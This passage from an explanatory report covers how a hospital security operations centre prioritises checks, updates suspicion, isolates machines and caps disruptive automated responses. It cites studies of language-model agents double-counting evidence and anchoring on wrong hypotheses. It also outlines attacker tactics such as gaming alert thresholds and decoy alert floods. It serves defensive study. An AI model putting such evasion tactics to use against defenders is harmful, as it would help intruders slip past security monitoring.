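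### How much to rely on alarms

In the alert games, the defender checks only alerts, so an attack that raises no alert escapes every check. Tong and colleagues removed one of their eight attacks from the test because it raised no alert. Research on guards and burglar alarms addresses the choice between answering alarms and patrolling.

Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016) note in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* that a guard who ignores alarms can do arbitrarily worse than one who uses them. If a guard can reach any of 100 identical rooms in time and a reliable alarm identifies the room being burgled, the guard stops every burglary. Without the alarm, a guard who picks rooms at random stops one burglary in 100, or one in 1,000 if there are 1,000 rooms.

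Basilico and colleagues report an earlier result that the guard's best strategy depends on how often alarms miss an attack. If they miss few attacks, the guard should wait in a good position and respond to alarms. If they miss many, the guard should patrol some of the rooms even when no alarm sounds.

Their model has no false alarms. A guard who had to answer 100 of them for every real one, as the hospital group does, would have less reason to stay at the desk. The hospital group still has a strong case for answering alerts, because a random alert has a 1% chance of being real, while a random harmless-looking event has about a one in ten million chance of being malicious (0.1 missed events among a million). But checking a quiet machine covers all its recent events, and answering alerts would be much less worthwhile by comparison if the attacker had found a method that the detector rarely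 notices.

### Evidence that lowers suspicion

The same odds calculation raises suspicion of a machine after an alert and lowers it after a clean check. Suppose each machine at a hospital site has a 1% chance of being compromised, and one raises an alert that is 30 times more likely on a compromised machine than on a healthy one. The odds that it is compromised rise from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23%, and the machine moves to the front of the queue.

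An analyst then checks the machine and finds nothing. If a check finds 80% of intrusions, a compromised machine looks clean 20% of the time, while a healthy one always does. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the machine is compromised by 0.2.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of compromise | Chance that the next check finds an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0.8% |
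| Alert | 30 to 99 | 23% | 19% |
| Alert, one clean check | 6 to 99 | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Alert, two clean checks | 1.2 to 99 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Alert, three clean checks | 0.24 to 99 | 0.24% | 0.2% |

After two clean checks of the machine that raised the alert, a third is only slightly more likely to find something than a first check of any other machine at the site. After three clean checks, that machine is about a quarter as likely to be compromised as an average one, so the SOC would do better to check almost any other machine.

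This assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an intrusion that escaped the first check is no more likely than any other to escape the second. That assumption is often false. If the intruder has hidden from a scanner, running the same scanner two more times adds no information. In the extreme case, where the scanner always gives the same answer for the same machine, the probability stays at 5.7% however often the analyst repeats the check.

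A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the scanner can never detect one intruder in ten, but has an eight-in-nine chance of detecting any other intruder on each check. It still catches 80% on a single check, so testing checks individually would not distinguish it from a scanner whose misses are independent. But after three clean checks, the probability of an intruder is 3% rather than 0.24%, about twelve times as high, and further scans can barely reduce it. The analyst would learn more from a different method, such as monitoring the machine's network traffic from another device, because an intruder on the machine cannot easily alter what that device records.

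### Tracking a whole network

Suspicion of a machine should also rise again over time, because it may have been compromised since its last check. If each healthy machine has a 0.05% chance a day of becoming compromised, the machine at 0.24% will be back at about 1% after 15 days without a check. If an intruder takes over the machine next to it, the probability should jump at once.

A partially observed decision model handles all of this together. (The full name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) The network has a true state, such as which machines the intruder controls, that the defender cannot see. Instead the defender keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and updates it in each period:

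- It shifts the probabilities to allow for what the intruder may have done since the last update, and for the defender's own last action.
- It multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the alerts and check results that actually came in.
- It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

The defender then chooses the action with the best expected result over the whole period ahead, given that belief. In this model, a check can be worthwhile just for what it reveals, because a more accurate belief leads to better actions later.

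Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, counted about 10^39 possible states in a simulated network of only a dozen or so machines. That is too many to give each one a probability, so their program uses a particle filter. It keeps a collection of guesses about the full state of the network, runs each one forward in the simulator, and retains only those that produce the alerts the defender actually saw. If 30% of the remaining guesses have the intruder on a particular server, the program estimates a 30% probability that the intruder is there.

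A neural network trained by trial and error chooses whether to inspect a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software or restore the machine completely. The program did clearly better than the highest-ranked earlier entry on the public leaderboard against an attacker that explored the network, but the two performed similarly against an attacker that already knew the way to its target.

The program's filter uses the simulator itself, so its predictions of how the intruder moves are right by construction, an advantage no SOC has. The intruder also follows a fixed script whatever the defender does. The security games simplify in almost the opposite way, with an attacker who adapts but little or no evidence accumulating about individual machines. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine an adaptive attacker with accumulating evidence. In its model, the attacker and the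 defender each hold beliefs about the other, language models help choose tactics, and the defender reorders its software patches as evidence comes in. The paper applies the model to a simulated contest over patching, so it remains a research design.

### Machines that change while nobody looks

Even with good beliefs about its machines, the hospital group has to divide 300 checks among 10,000 of them. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the classic puzzle, a gambler must choose which of several to play next. The problem is restless when the slot machines the gambler isn't playing also change, as unchecked computers do.

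An exact solution would have to consider every combination of beliefs about all 10,000 machines. A common shortcut, the Whittle index, gives each machine a score of its own and checks the machines with the highest scores. The score is the highest price at which it would still be worth paying for a check of that machine now, rather than waiting. Suppose that intrusions arrive at random with a small daily probability h, that an undetected intruder costs v a day, and that a check always finds and removes the intruder. For a machine last checked T days ago, the score is then roughly

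index = v × h × T² / 2

The index rises with the square of the waiting time, whereas the expected damage from one more day's delay, v × h × T, rises only in proportion to it. This leads to a surprising division of routine checks. Suppose 100 of the hospital's machines are servers on which the expected loss (v × h) is 100 times that of an ordinary machine, and that all 300 checks go on routine inspection:

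| How often servers are checked | Interval for servers | Interval for other machines | Average loss (equal checks = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as other machines | 33 days | 33 days | 100 |
| 100 times as often, in proportion to risk | 16 hours | 66 days | 100 |
| 10 times as often, following the index | 3.6 days | 36 days | 60 |

Checking machines in proportion to their risk works no better here than checking them all equally. The servers get so many checks that each extra one finds very little, while intruders on the other machines stay twice as long. The index gives a machine with 100 times the risk only ten times the checks, and the average loss falls by 40%.

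The index has the weakness described at the start of this section, because an attacker who learns the schedule can start just after a check. If a theft takes two days and the hospital checks the server exactly every 3.6 days, an attacker who knows the schedule never gets caught. If the checks come at random with the same average gap, they have a 42% chance of catching any two-day theft. But random checks do worse against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, since fixed checks would catch that attacker 55% of the time.

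### When to stop looking and act

A SOC must eventually stop collecting evidence about a machine and either isolate it or turn to something else. Waiting brings better information but gives any intruder more time. Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with such decisions. Le and Stadler cite earlier work by Hammar and Stadler that used it to learn policies for preventing intrusions.

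The solution is often a set of thresholds on the probability of an intrusion. Suppose an analyst has time to check a machine once more, which takes an hour and costs £100 in working time. Isolating a healthy machine costs £2,000 in lost work. An intruder does £5,000 of damage during the check, and £50,000 if the analyst leaves the machine alone. The check again finds 80% of intrusions.

If p is the probability that the machine is compromised, isolating it now costs £2,000 × (1 − p) on average, and leaving it alone costs £50,000 × p. Checking first costs £100 plus £15,000 × p, which is made up of £5,000 for the delay and £10,000 for the one intrusion in five that the check misses. (This assumes that the analyst isolates the machine only if the check finds something.) Comparing the three gives:

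- below about 0.3%, leave the machine alone
- between 0.3% and 11%, check it first
- above 11%, isolate it immediately

With these costs, the analyst should isolate the machine whose alert put it at 23% before investigating further. A machine that has dropped to 0.24% after three clean checks isn't worth checking again. If the first machine ran an operating theatre and isolating it wrongly cost £20,000, the upper threshold would rise from 11% to 57%, and the analyst should check the machine before isolating it, even though the evidence about the intruder is the same.

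These thresholds assume that intruders don't manipulate the alerts. If intruders learn that the hospital isolates ordinary machines at 11%, they can try to trigger just enough alerts to get healthy machines disconnected, or few enough to stay below the threshold.

### Unknown values and half-informed attackers

Real defenders and attackers know far less than the players in the game models. A hospital cannot reliably estimate what its systems are worth to itself, let alone to a criminal, and an outsider is unlikely to know that the SOC checks one server 67% of the time. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), an overview of the field, acknowledges that players may have only partial or noisy observations and may not even share an understanding of the game.

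The usual defense of assuming a well-informed attacker is that it errs on the safe side. Tong and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game, a less informed attacker can only make the defender better off. Schlenker and colleagues add that the defender's best strategy in such a game is the same whether the attacker observes it first or both sides move at once. With odds of 2/3 and 1/3 in the three-system example, the defender loses at most 3.33 on average, whatever the attacker knows or wants.

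However, that guarantee can mean larger losses when attackers don't study the defence. If they always go for the top system, always checking it would reduce the loss to zero, while the random odds would still lose 3.33. Against attackers who do study the defence, always checking the top system loses 5. So in this example the random odds are worth using only if more than two-thirds of attackers study the defence. Tong and colleagues found something similar in their fraud test. Against a simple attacker who went for the most damaging frauds first, Yan's method beat theirs by 8% with a small budget and 13% with a large one. But a smarter attacker could make Yan's method nearly 18% worse, while theirs held up.

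How much attackers know is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between an employee who has worked at the hospital for ten years and a criminal who bought a stolen password yesterday. Some models now let this knowledge vary. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares attackers with three levels of information, including one who knows nothing reliable about the defence because decoys and frequent network changes have spoiled the reconnaissance. Liu and colleagues instead allow attackers to sometimes pick a worse target.

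The objection about values is harder to answer. Tong and colleagues found that misjudging the attacker's resources worsened their results by only about 5% in the intrusion test, but they did not test wrong estimates of the losses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) tries to base its values on the breach of the casino company MGM Resorts, and counts what attackers spend on stolen credentials and phishing as well as what the defender loses. One breach is a weak basis for setting values elsewhere, though it is probably better than inventing them.

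Errors do the most harm on systems that the defender has decided never to check. If the third system in the example is really worth 6 instead of 2, perhaps because it holds a password for something important, an informed attacker will take it unopposed and gain 6. The defender could guard against this by treating it as worth 6 and checking the three systems with probabilities of 57%, 14% and 29%. The attacker would then gain at most 4.29, whether the third system is worth 2 or 6. If it is worth 2, the original policy is better because it limits the gain to 3.33. The cautious policy is therefore the better of the two only if there is more than about a 36% chance that the third system is worth 6.

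## When the defender fixes on one suspected intruder

A SOC that has found a real intruder should concentrate on that intruder. If someone has stolen an administrator's password at the hospital group, the machines most worth checking are those the password gives access to, and it may be right to use 200 of the day's 300 checks on them. Fixation means continuing to concentrate on one suspected intruder more than the evidence justifies, and neglecting other machines as a result. In both cases, a dashboard would show one incident taking most of the checks.

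The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the next check would avoid more loss per minute somewhere else. The average result so far is a poor guide to this. Suppose the SOC checks 60 machines that the stolen password opens, starting with the likeliest. It finds eight compromised machines in the first 20 checks, one in the next 20, and none in the last 20. Overall, 15% of the checks found something, compared with 1% for ordinary alerts. But a 61st check, on a machine with an even weaker link to the password, may well be worth less than opening an ordinary alert.

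### Looking harder produces more alerts

A SOC that suspects a machine usually watches it more closely, with more detailed logs, lower thresholds and extra searches. The hospital's detector reads 100 events a day from an average machine and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, so a healthy machine raises a false alert about once every ten days. If the SOC turns on detailed logging for one suspect and the detector reads 10,000 events a day from it, it will raise ten false alerts a day even if it is healthy. Any score that adds up alerts by machine then puts the suspect at the top of the queue, which seems to justify watching it even more closely.

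Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same loop in software that sends police to places where police have already recorded crime. They used a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn holds balls of two colours, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The balls are suspicious signs on two identical, healthy machines, A and B, which start with one sign each. The SOC picks a machine to check with probability proportional to the number of signs found on it so far. A check on either machine has the same chance (say 30%) of finding something odd but harmless, which the SOC records as another sign on that machine. Checks that find nothing don't change the counts.

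The first new sign is equally likely to come from either machine. If it comes from A, then A has two of the three signs and gets two-thirds of the checks, so the next new sign comes from A with a probability of 2/3. After two new signs, the possibilities are:

- both from A: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- one from each: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
- both from B: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The same pattern continues. After 99 new signs, all 100 possible splits between A and B are equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the checks settles down to a fixed value, and that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. So in one run in five, a single machine ends up with more than nine-tenths of the checks, although the machines are identical. The SOC's own records would appear to support this, since more than nine-tenths of the signs really did come from that machine. (A SOC that always checked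 the machine with the most signs, instead of sharing checks in proportion, would lock on to one machine at the first new sign.)

When the machines differ slightly, the long-run split is more extreme. If checks turn up signs 10% of the time on one machine and 11% on the other, Ensign and colleagues show that the second eventually gets all the checks. But an even split typically takes about 30 billion signs to reach nine to one, so in practice luck in the first few checks matters much more than such a small difference.

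Dividing signs by checks removes the loop. If A has had 900 checks and 270 signs, and B has had 100 checks and 30 signs, A has nine times as many signs, but the rate is 30% for both. A SOC that allocated its checks by rate would go back to checking the two machines equally. It would have to record the checks that found nothing and keep checking both machines, because it can't calculate a rate for a machine it doesn't check.

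Ensign and colleagues' correction works on the same principle. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, the software should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and only 10% of those from the other area. They tested this in simulations based on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, using the two areas with the most recorded crime. Based on the estimated rates, 56.7% of the police should have gone to the first area. The uncorrected urn model sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%.

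The loop is weaker when some evidence arrives whether or not anyone is looking. In the policing model, residents' crime reports reduce the error but don't remove it. The hospital's ordinary alerts have a similar effect because the detector reads events from every machine. A SOC can therefore limit the problem by ranking machines on alerts raised at standard settings and counting alerts from extra monitoring separately.

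### Incidents that absorb unrelated alerts

Grouping software can produce the same effect without anyone looking harder. Suppose an incident starts with one laptop and an administrator's account that logs in to 50 machines a day. If the software adds every alert that shares a machine or an account with the incident, those 50 machines will contribute about five false alerts a day even if none of them is compromised. Some of the new alerts involve other accounts, which link the incident to more machines. After a week, the incident has at least 35 unrelated alerts and looks like an intruder moving steadily through the network.

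If a second intruder is on one of those 50 machines, the software adds that intruder's alerts too, and an analyst will probably read them as the first intruder's next step. Microsoft Defender's limit on repeated features would not help much, because 35 alerts of different kinds would still add up. A stricter grouping rule, such as ignoring accounts that log in to more than a few machines, would keep these alerts out. It would also split some real intrusions, because administrators' accounts log in to many machines, which makes them attractive to intruders as well as a source of bad links.

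### Agreement that is only repetition

Cooperating agents can turn one weak clue into what looks like several. Suppose one agent sees an odd login on a server and notes a possible intruder. A second agent reads the note while investigating a laptop, and reports that the laptop contacted a suspicious server. A third summarises these as two findings. The first agent reads the summary and becomes more confident that there is an intruder, though no agent has collected new evidence about the server since the login.

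If a clue should raise the probability of compromise from 1% to about 9%, counting it three times raises it to 91%.

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have long known about this error, which they call double counting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then k reports are worth

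k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

Language models often fail to make this adjustment. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models as judges of claims backed by several news reports. Gemini Pro accepted 76% of one set of false claims when the three reports were identical, and all of them when the reports were worded differently. Another model, Flash, accepted only 20% of claims backed by ten copies when a note identified all ten as reprints of one story. With three copies it still accepted 79%, and the note had no effect on Flash when the wording differed. The note made no significant difference to two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. This is worrying for a SOC because agents that summarise one another's notes constantly reword them.

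Adding a vote or a reviewer may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even under majority voting or review by a judge with access to the original material. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. A false suspicion might likewise outlast the alert that started it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a possible failure in which agreement grows at every step although no agent was confident to begin with, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

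### Keeping to the first hypothesis

A single agent can also fix on a suspect. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten language models a search tool and questions about invented people and events. Each model could make only a few searches. Some questions came with a wrong guess from the user, who said they weren't sure and asked the model to check.

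The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models with usable results. The other three, all made by Anthropic, showed no detectable effect. Of the affected models, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search for the suggested name, which made it 55.5 points less likely to find any evidence against the guess. MiniMax M2.5 usually found that evidence, but in nearly half of the cases where it opened a document contradicting the guess, it apparently answered with the guess anyway.

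Earlier work on a dead end also made most models less likely to change strategy. Xiao and Yu started models with either a record of ten fruitless steps or an equally long record of neutral ones, and eight of nine models switched less often after the fruitless steps. For seven of them the difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next switched only 23.5% of the time, compared with 87% after the neutral record. In a related comparison, telling the model that the work was its own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. So giving a stalled investigation to a new agent, along with the full case notes, may not make a change of strategy more likely.

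These were short fictional documents, and an agent reading security logs might behave differently, but a simpler puzzle points the same way. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three rising numbers, so someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tested only sets like 8-10-12 would always get a yes. Six of the 29 people got the rule right the first time they announced one. They had tested an average of 1.79 sets that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eleven language models, which also mostly tested sets that fitted their guess. The models that did this less tended to find more of the rules.

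An agent's first hypothesis can lean towards a false alarm or towards an attack. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to dismiss attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o-mini recognised 47 of 55 real attacks but only 46 of 80 false alarms. An agent like that at the hospital would have many false suspects to fix on.

### Decoys and floods

An intruder can deliberately cause fixation by launching a noisier attack elsewhere. The best-known possible case is the 2011 theft of customer data from Sony's PlayStation Network. Sony told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its security teams had been busy with an attack that flooded its services with traffic, and that this may have made the theft harder to notice. It did not know whether those attackers were working with the thieves. The breach at the retailer Target, which *CORTEX* cites,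 is weaker evidence of this tactic because the security software's alerts were lost among many others, and that noise need not have been deliberate.

A flood of harmless alerts makes a real one less likely to be checked. If the hospital's SOC picks 300 of its 1,010 alerts at random, an intruder who raises one alert has a 30% chance of attracting a check. If the intruder also provokes 2,000 harmless alerts on another machine, the chance drops to 10%. Grouping software can undo this by folding the 2,000 into one incident, but that puts a very large incident at the top of the hospital's queue, which may distract the SOC from the real alert just as well.

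There is little experimental evidence on how security analysts respond. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (2022) lists habits that researchers have described in intelligence analysts, including holding on to conclusions after the hypothesis behind them has been discredited, but it gives no rates. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced a platform for experiments on security analysts and announced a study of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. The paper reports no results on anchoring.

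The evidence on defenders trained in a simulator is indirect. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined the winner of CAGE Challenge 2, a contest on a small simulated network. About 56% of its actions were attempts to remove an intruder from a machine, but fewer than one in 200 of those attempts targeted a machine where removal could have worked. This wasted attention but was probably not fixation, because the defender used removal as its default when it had nothing to respond to, and removal carried no penalty in the simulator. Each run also had only one intruder, so a defender that fixed on it would have lost nothing.

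None of these experiments gave an automated defender a limited number of checks, a conspicuous suspect and a quieter second intruder, and then counted what it overlooked, so direct evidence is missing. An exercise with two intrusions at once could provide it. The urn shows that the loop can occur, and the language-model tests show that some of its components are common. How often it happens in working SOCs, and how much harm it does there, is unknown. The existing evidence seems enough to justify only inexpensive precautions.

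### Remedies and what they cost

An inspection floor reserves a minimum share of checks for machines with no current alert. A floor of 10% would give the hospital 30 such checks a day. If 20 of its 10,000 machines hide an intruder who raises no alerts, a random machine with no alert has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. The floor then finds more intrusions overall if the lowest-ranked alerts it displaces have less than a 0.2% chance of being real. If each check catches 80% of intrusions, the reserved checks would find a hidden intruder about once every three weeks.

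That is a modest gain, and with fewer hidden intruders the floor would be a net loss. But these checks also give the SOC its only unbiased estimate of how much its detectors miss, and that estimate should determine the size of the floor. Basilico and colleagues set a stricter minimum, requiring enough guards that at least one can reach any target before a break-in there succeeds. The hospital can't come close to this, because thirty checks a day reach each machine only about once every 333 days. Its floor samples the network but does little to protect any particular machine.

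A cap limits the share of checks that one incident can take. With a cap of 40%, or 120 checks a day, the SOC would always have 180 left for everything else. But when an incident is real and large, the cap delays the response. If an intruder has reached 200 machines, 80 of them wait until the next day to be checked, which could be disastrous if the intruder is encrypting files. The cap probably works better as a point where someone has to justify continuing, by comparing recent finds in the incident with finds elsewhere. A cap also makes bad grouping more harmful, because a second intruder whose alerts are grouped into the same incident has to share its 120 checks.

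A second investigator that cannot see the first one's conclusion can catch errors that the first would defend. The tests by Tsegai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The best of their five simpler agent designs missed 40% of the attack alerts, but all five missed only 26 of the 225, or 12%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine. Separate investigations with one model therefore repeat some errors but still help a lot. Using all five designs requires five investigations per alert and produces more false alarms, since at least one agent would have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

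*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents with the same model or similar instructions can make correlated errors, which is a reason to use a different model for the second investigation. The second investigator also needs to run its own searches. In Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA system, the challenger and the judge rely on the evidence the first agent gathers. In a second simulated company, AIDA missed one attack because the first agent's search had found only the original alert, and the other two agents agreed with its verdict.

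The challenger and judge were good at correcting false suspicions. They overturned 31 of the first agent's verdicts on the original 1,247 alerts, and all 31 were harmless alerts that it had called attacks. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes were hostile automated access. The challenger pointed out that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and that the records showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network.

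A SOC can require that kind of rival explanation from the start. In the puzzles Jhaveri and colleagues used, two methods of making a model consider the opposite of its guess raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. One method, which asked for two complementary rules at once, also increased the text per turn by about 40% in the five models with available figures. It lowered the average success rate from 19% to 13% in the five models that answered without such reasoning.

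Xiao and Yu's results were just as uneven. An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The hospital would have to test the instruction on the model it uses, and repeat the test when it changes models.

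Agents can also label each finding with the original observation behind it, so that a later agent counts repeated reports only once. But this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count only the first report from each source. This lost nothing when the reports from a source were exact copies, but when their errors were independent, each report should have counted separately. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probabilities. In a SOC, two different detectors on one machine may share a source without being copies, so labels should record which data each finding used as well as which machine it came from.

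Suspicion should also fall after clean checks, as it does when the SOC updates the odds after each result. Letting old evidence expire is not a substitute. Ensign and colleagues' simulated urn randomly dropped 1% of its records each round and still produced a runaway feedback loop, because new records arrived in the same lopsided proportions. In the two-machine example, expiry could even make things worse, because if B's last sign expires, B gets no more checks and can never acquire another sign. Lowering suspicion after clean checks carries the risk already described for repeated scans, that the tool may clear an intruder it cannot detect.

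### Warning signs that an operator can measure

Most of what an operator needs is already in the SOC's records, provided that these include the checks that found nothing. Useful measures include:

- the share of checks that went to the top incident, and how many of the latest ones found something
- the time since the SOC last checked its most neglected machine
- the share of the incident's alerts that came from monitoring the SOC added after it became suspicious
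- the number of original observations behind the incident, after removing summaries and repeats
- how often investigations end with a different explanation from the one they started with

The time since the most neglected machine was last checked can be alarmingly long even when the inspection floor works as intended. If the hospital picks its 30 quiet machines at random each day, about 5% of its machines, or 500, will go 1,000 days without one of these checks. If half of these checks went to the machines that had waited longest, the maximum wait would fall to about 667 days, and the other half would stay unpredictable.

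A high share of checks on the top incident is harder to interpret. If 70% of checks go to one incident and recent ones keep finding compromised machines, the SOC's focus is justified. If the last 50 found nothing, the SOC may have fixed on the wrong suspect, but 50 checks are not many. Even if each had a 6% chance of finding something, all 50 would come up empty about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below an ordinary alert's 1% would take about 300 empty checks, the hospital's entire daily allotment. It therefore makes sense to bring in a second investigator after 50 empty checks, long before the evidence is conclusive.

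## Choosing a response and limiting the damage it can do

When a SOC has good reason to suspect a machine, its options range from reading a few more logs to disconnecting a whole hospital. Most of them disrupt innocent people as well as intruders. They differ in how easily the SOC can reverse them and in their blast radius, meaning the number and importance of the systems that one action can disrupt. The table lists them from mildest to harshest.

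| Response | How to reverse it | What a mistake disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | Nothing to reverse | Only the SOC's own time |
| Add monitoring | Turn it off | Little, though the machine may slow down and will raise more false alerts |
| Restrict one connection | Remove the block | Anything that relies on that connection |
| Suspend a session | The user logs in again | A few minutes of one person's work |
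| Disable an account | Re-enable it | Everything that person or program does |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Its users, and every system that depends on it |
| Restore a machine from a clean image | Impossible without a backup | The same as isolation, plus any files and evidence that the wipe destroys |
| Cut off a site | Reconnect it and work through the backlog | Everyone there, and about 2,000 machines in the hospital group |

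The order is only approximate, since disabling the account that runs the hospital's nightly backups could do more harm than isolating a receptionist's laptop. There are also steps in between, such as "containing" a user, which Microsoft describes as limiting what the account can do on protected machines without disabling the account.

Mild responses have their own risks. If the SOC only suspends the session, an intruder who has stolen a password can log straight back in, and will now know that someone has noticed.

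### How likely an intrusion has to be

Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, C the cost of acting if it is healthy, and L the loss that the action averts if it is compromised. (L is what remains after subtracting the disruption that the action causes even when it is right.) Acting wrongly costs (1 − p) × C on average, and failing to act costs p × L. The SOC should therefore act when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

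p > C / (C + L)

| Machine | Cost of a wrongful isolation (C) | Loss averted (L) | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | £200 | £20,000 | 1% |
| Hospital server | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | 33% |

The laptop's threshold is so low that an average alert at the hospital group, which has about a 1% chance of being real, roughly meets it. If all 1,010 of a day's alerts concerned laptops, isolating every laptop would cost about £200,000 in lost work on the 1,000 healthy ones and prevent about £200,000 of damage on the other 10, so isolating them all would be about as good under the formula as isolating none.

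L is easy to overestimate, because isolating a machine doesn't help much if the intruder has already moved elsewhere. If isolating the laptop averts only £5,000 of damage, the threshold rises to nearly 4%. Microsoft describes a 2023 attack in which its software protected machines by containing a compromised account that the attackers were using to try to encrypt files over the network. Later that day, the attackers tried again with other accounts, and the software contained those too. A defender that had stopped after the first account would have averted much less damage.

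The formula also compares isolation only with doing nothing. Suppose the SOC could instead block the server's connections to the internet, which costs £5,000 if the server is healthy and averts a loss of £400,000 if it is compromised. Blocking is worth doing when the probability of compromise is above 1.2%. Compared with blocking, isolation averts a further £600,000 if the server is compromised but costs a further £495,000 if it is healthy, so the same formula gives a threshold for isolation of 45% instead of 33%. A good mild option raises the threshold for a harsher one, as the option of a further check did in the earlier example of an ordinary machine, where the threshold for isolation rose from about 4% to 11%.

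### Why a rule for one machine fails for a fleet

Detectors recognise many malicious files by a signature, which is a pattern in the file. Suppose a vendor releases a faulty signature that matches a harmless program on 2,000 of the hospital's laptops. A defender that follows the laptop rule will isolate all of them, at a cost of £400,000. If it needs a person's approval to isolate more than 50, the mistake costs £10,000 before the defender has to stop and ask. This cap limits disruptive actions, unlike the earlier cap on the share of checks that one incident can take.

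The rule can fail for 2,000 laptops even when each isolation is worthwhile on average. One reason is that isolating a laptop does more harm when many others are isolated too. A nurse whose laptop stops working can borrow another, but not if everyone else's has stopped as well. Another reason is that the number of matches is itself evidence. An intruder rarely reaches 2,000 laptops within a minute, while a faulty signature can easily match that many, so the estimated probability that each laptop is compromised should fall as the matches increase.

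The most important reason is that the 2,000 decisions share a cause, so checking a few laptops shows whether the rest are infected. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all 2,000 are infected and a 95% chance that the signature is wrong. Isolating them all immediately wastes £380,000 on average. Isolating 50 and investigating them first wastes £9,500 on average, plus any damage the delay allows if the infection is real. On these figures, the cap is better as long as the delay costs less than about £3,800 for each infected laptop left connected.

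Security software has made mistakes like this on a large scale. In April 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus software treat svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, as a virus. Affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent surgery. In January 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender caused one of its rules to delete shortcuts to ordinary programs. Microsoft withdrew the rule, but administrators had to run a script to recreate the deleted shortcuts.

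Legitimate users can lose access in the same way. In April 2025 Microsoft found that it had mistakenly recorded some customers' login tokens, the temporary credentials that keep people logged in, and it cancelled them. This set off false warnings that the users' credentials might have leaked, and administrators reported that accounts had locked as a result. (The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a different kind of failure, in which a faulty update crashed machines directly.)

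These cases show how large such mistakes can become, but not how common they are, because a SOC that isolates one healthy laptop has little reason to publicise it.

### Infections that spread faster than people answer

The case against caps is that some infections spread too quickly for anyone to approve each step. If an infection starts on one laptop and doubles every five minutes, it reaches 8 laptops after 15 minutes and 64 after half an hour. At £20,000 per laptop, the damage after half an hour is £1.28 million, more than three times the cost of the faulty signature. If a hospital required a person to approve every isolation and took half an hour to find that person, it would avoid the loss from the faulty signature but not the larger loss from the infection.

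A cap of 50 isolations does no harm if the defender acts early. At 15 minutes, the defender would isolate all 8 infected laptops. But if it first noticed the infection at 30 minutes, it would isolate 50 laptops and leave 14 connected. The number of connected, infected laptops would return to 64 in about 11 minutes, so reaching the cap in the middle of an outbreak can waste most of the work already done.

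The hospital can answer this by setting different caps for different machines and different strengths of evidence. The figures below are only an illustration.

| Machine and evidence | Isolations before a person must agree | Cost if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, one signature match | 50 | £10,000 |
| Laptop, encrypting files after contact with a known infected machine | 500 | £100,000 |
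| Server, one signature match | 0 | £0 |
| Server, two independent kinds of evidence | 1 | £500,000 |

Managers can use the last column to choose a cap by dividing the most they are willing to lose to one mistake by the cost of a single wrongful isolation.

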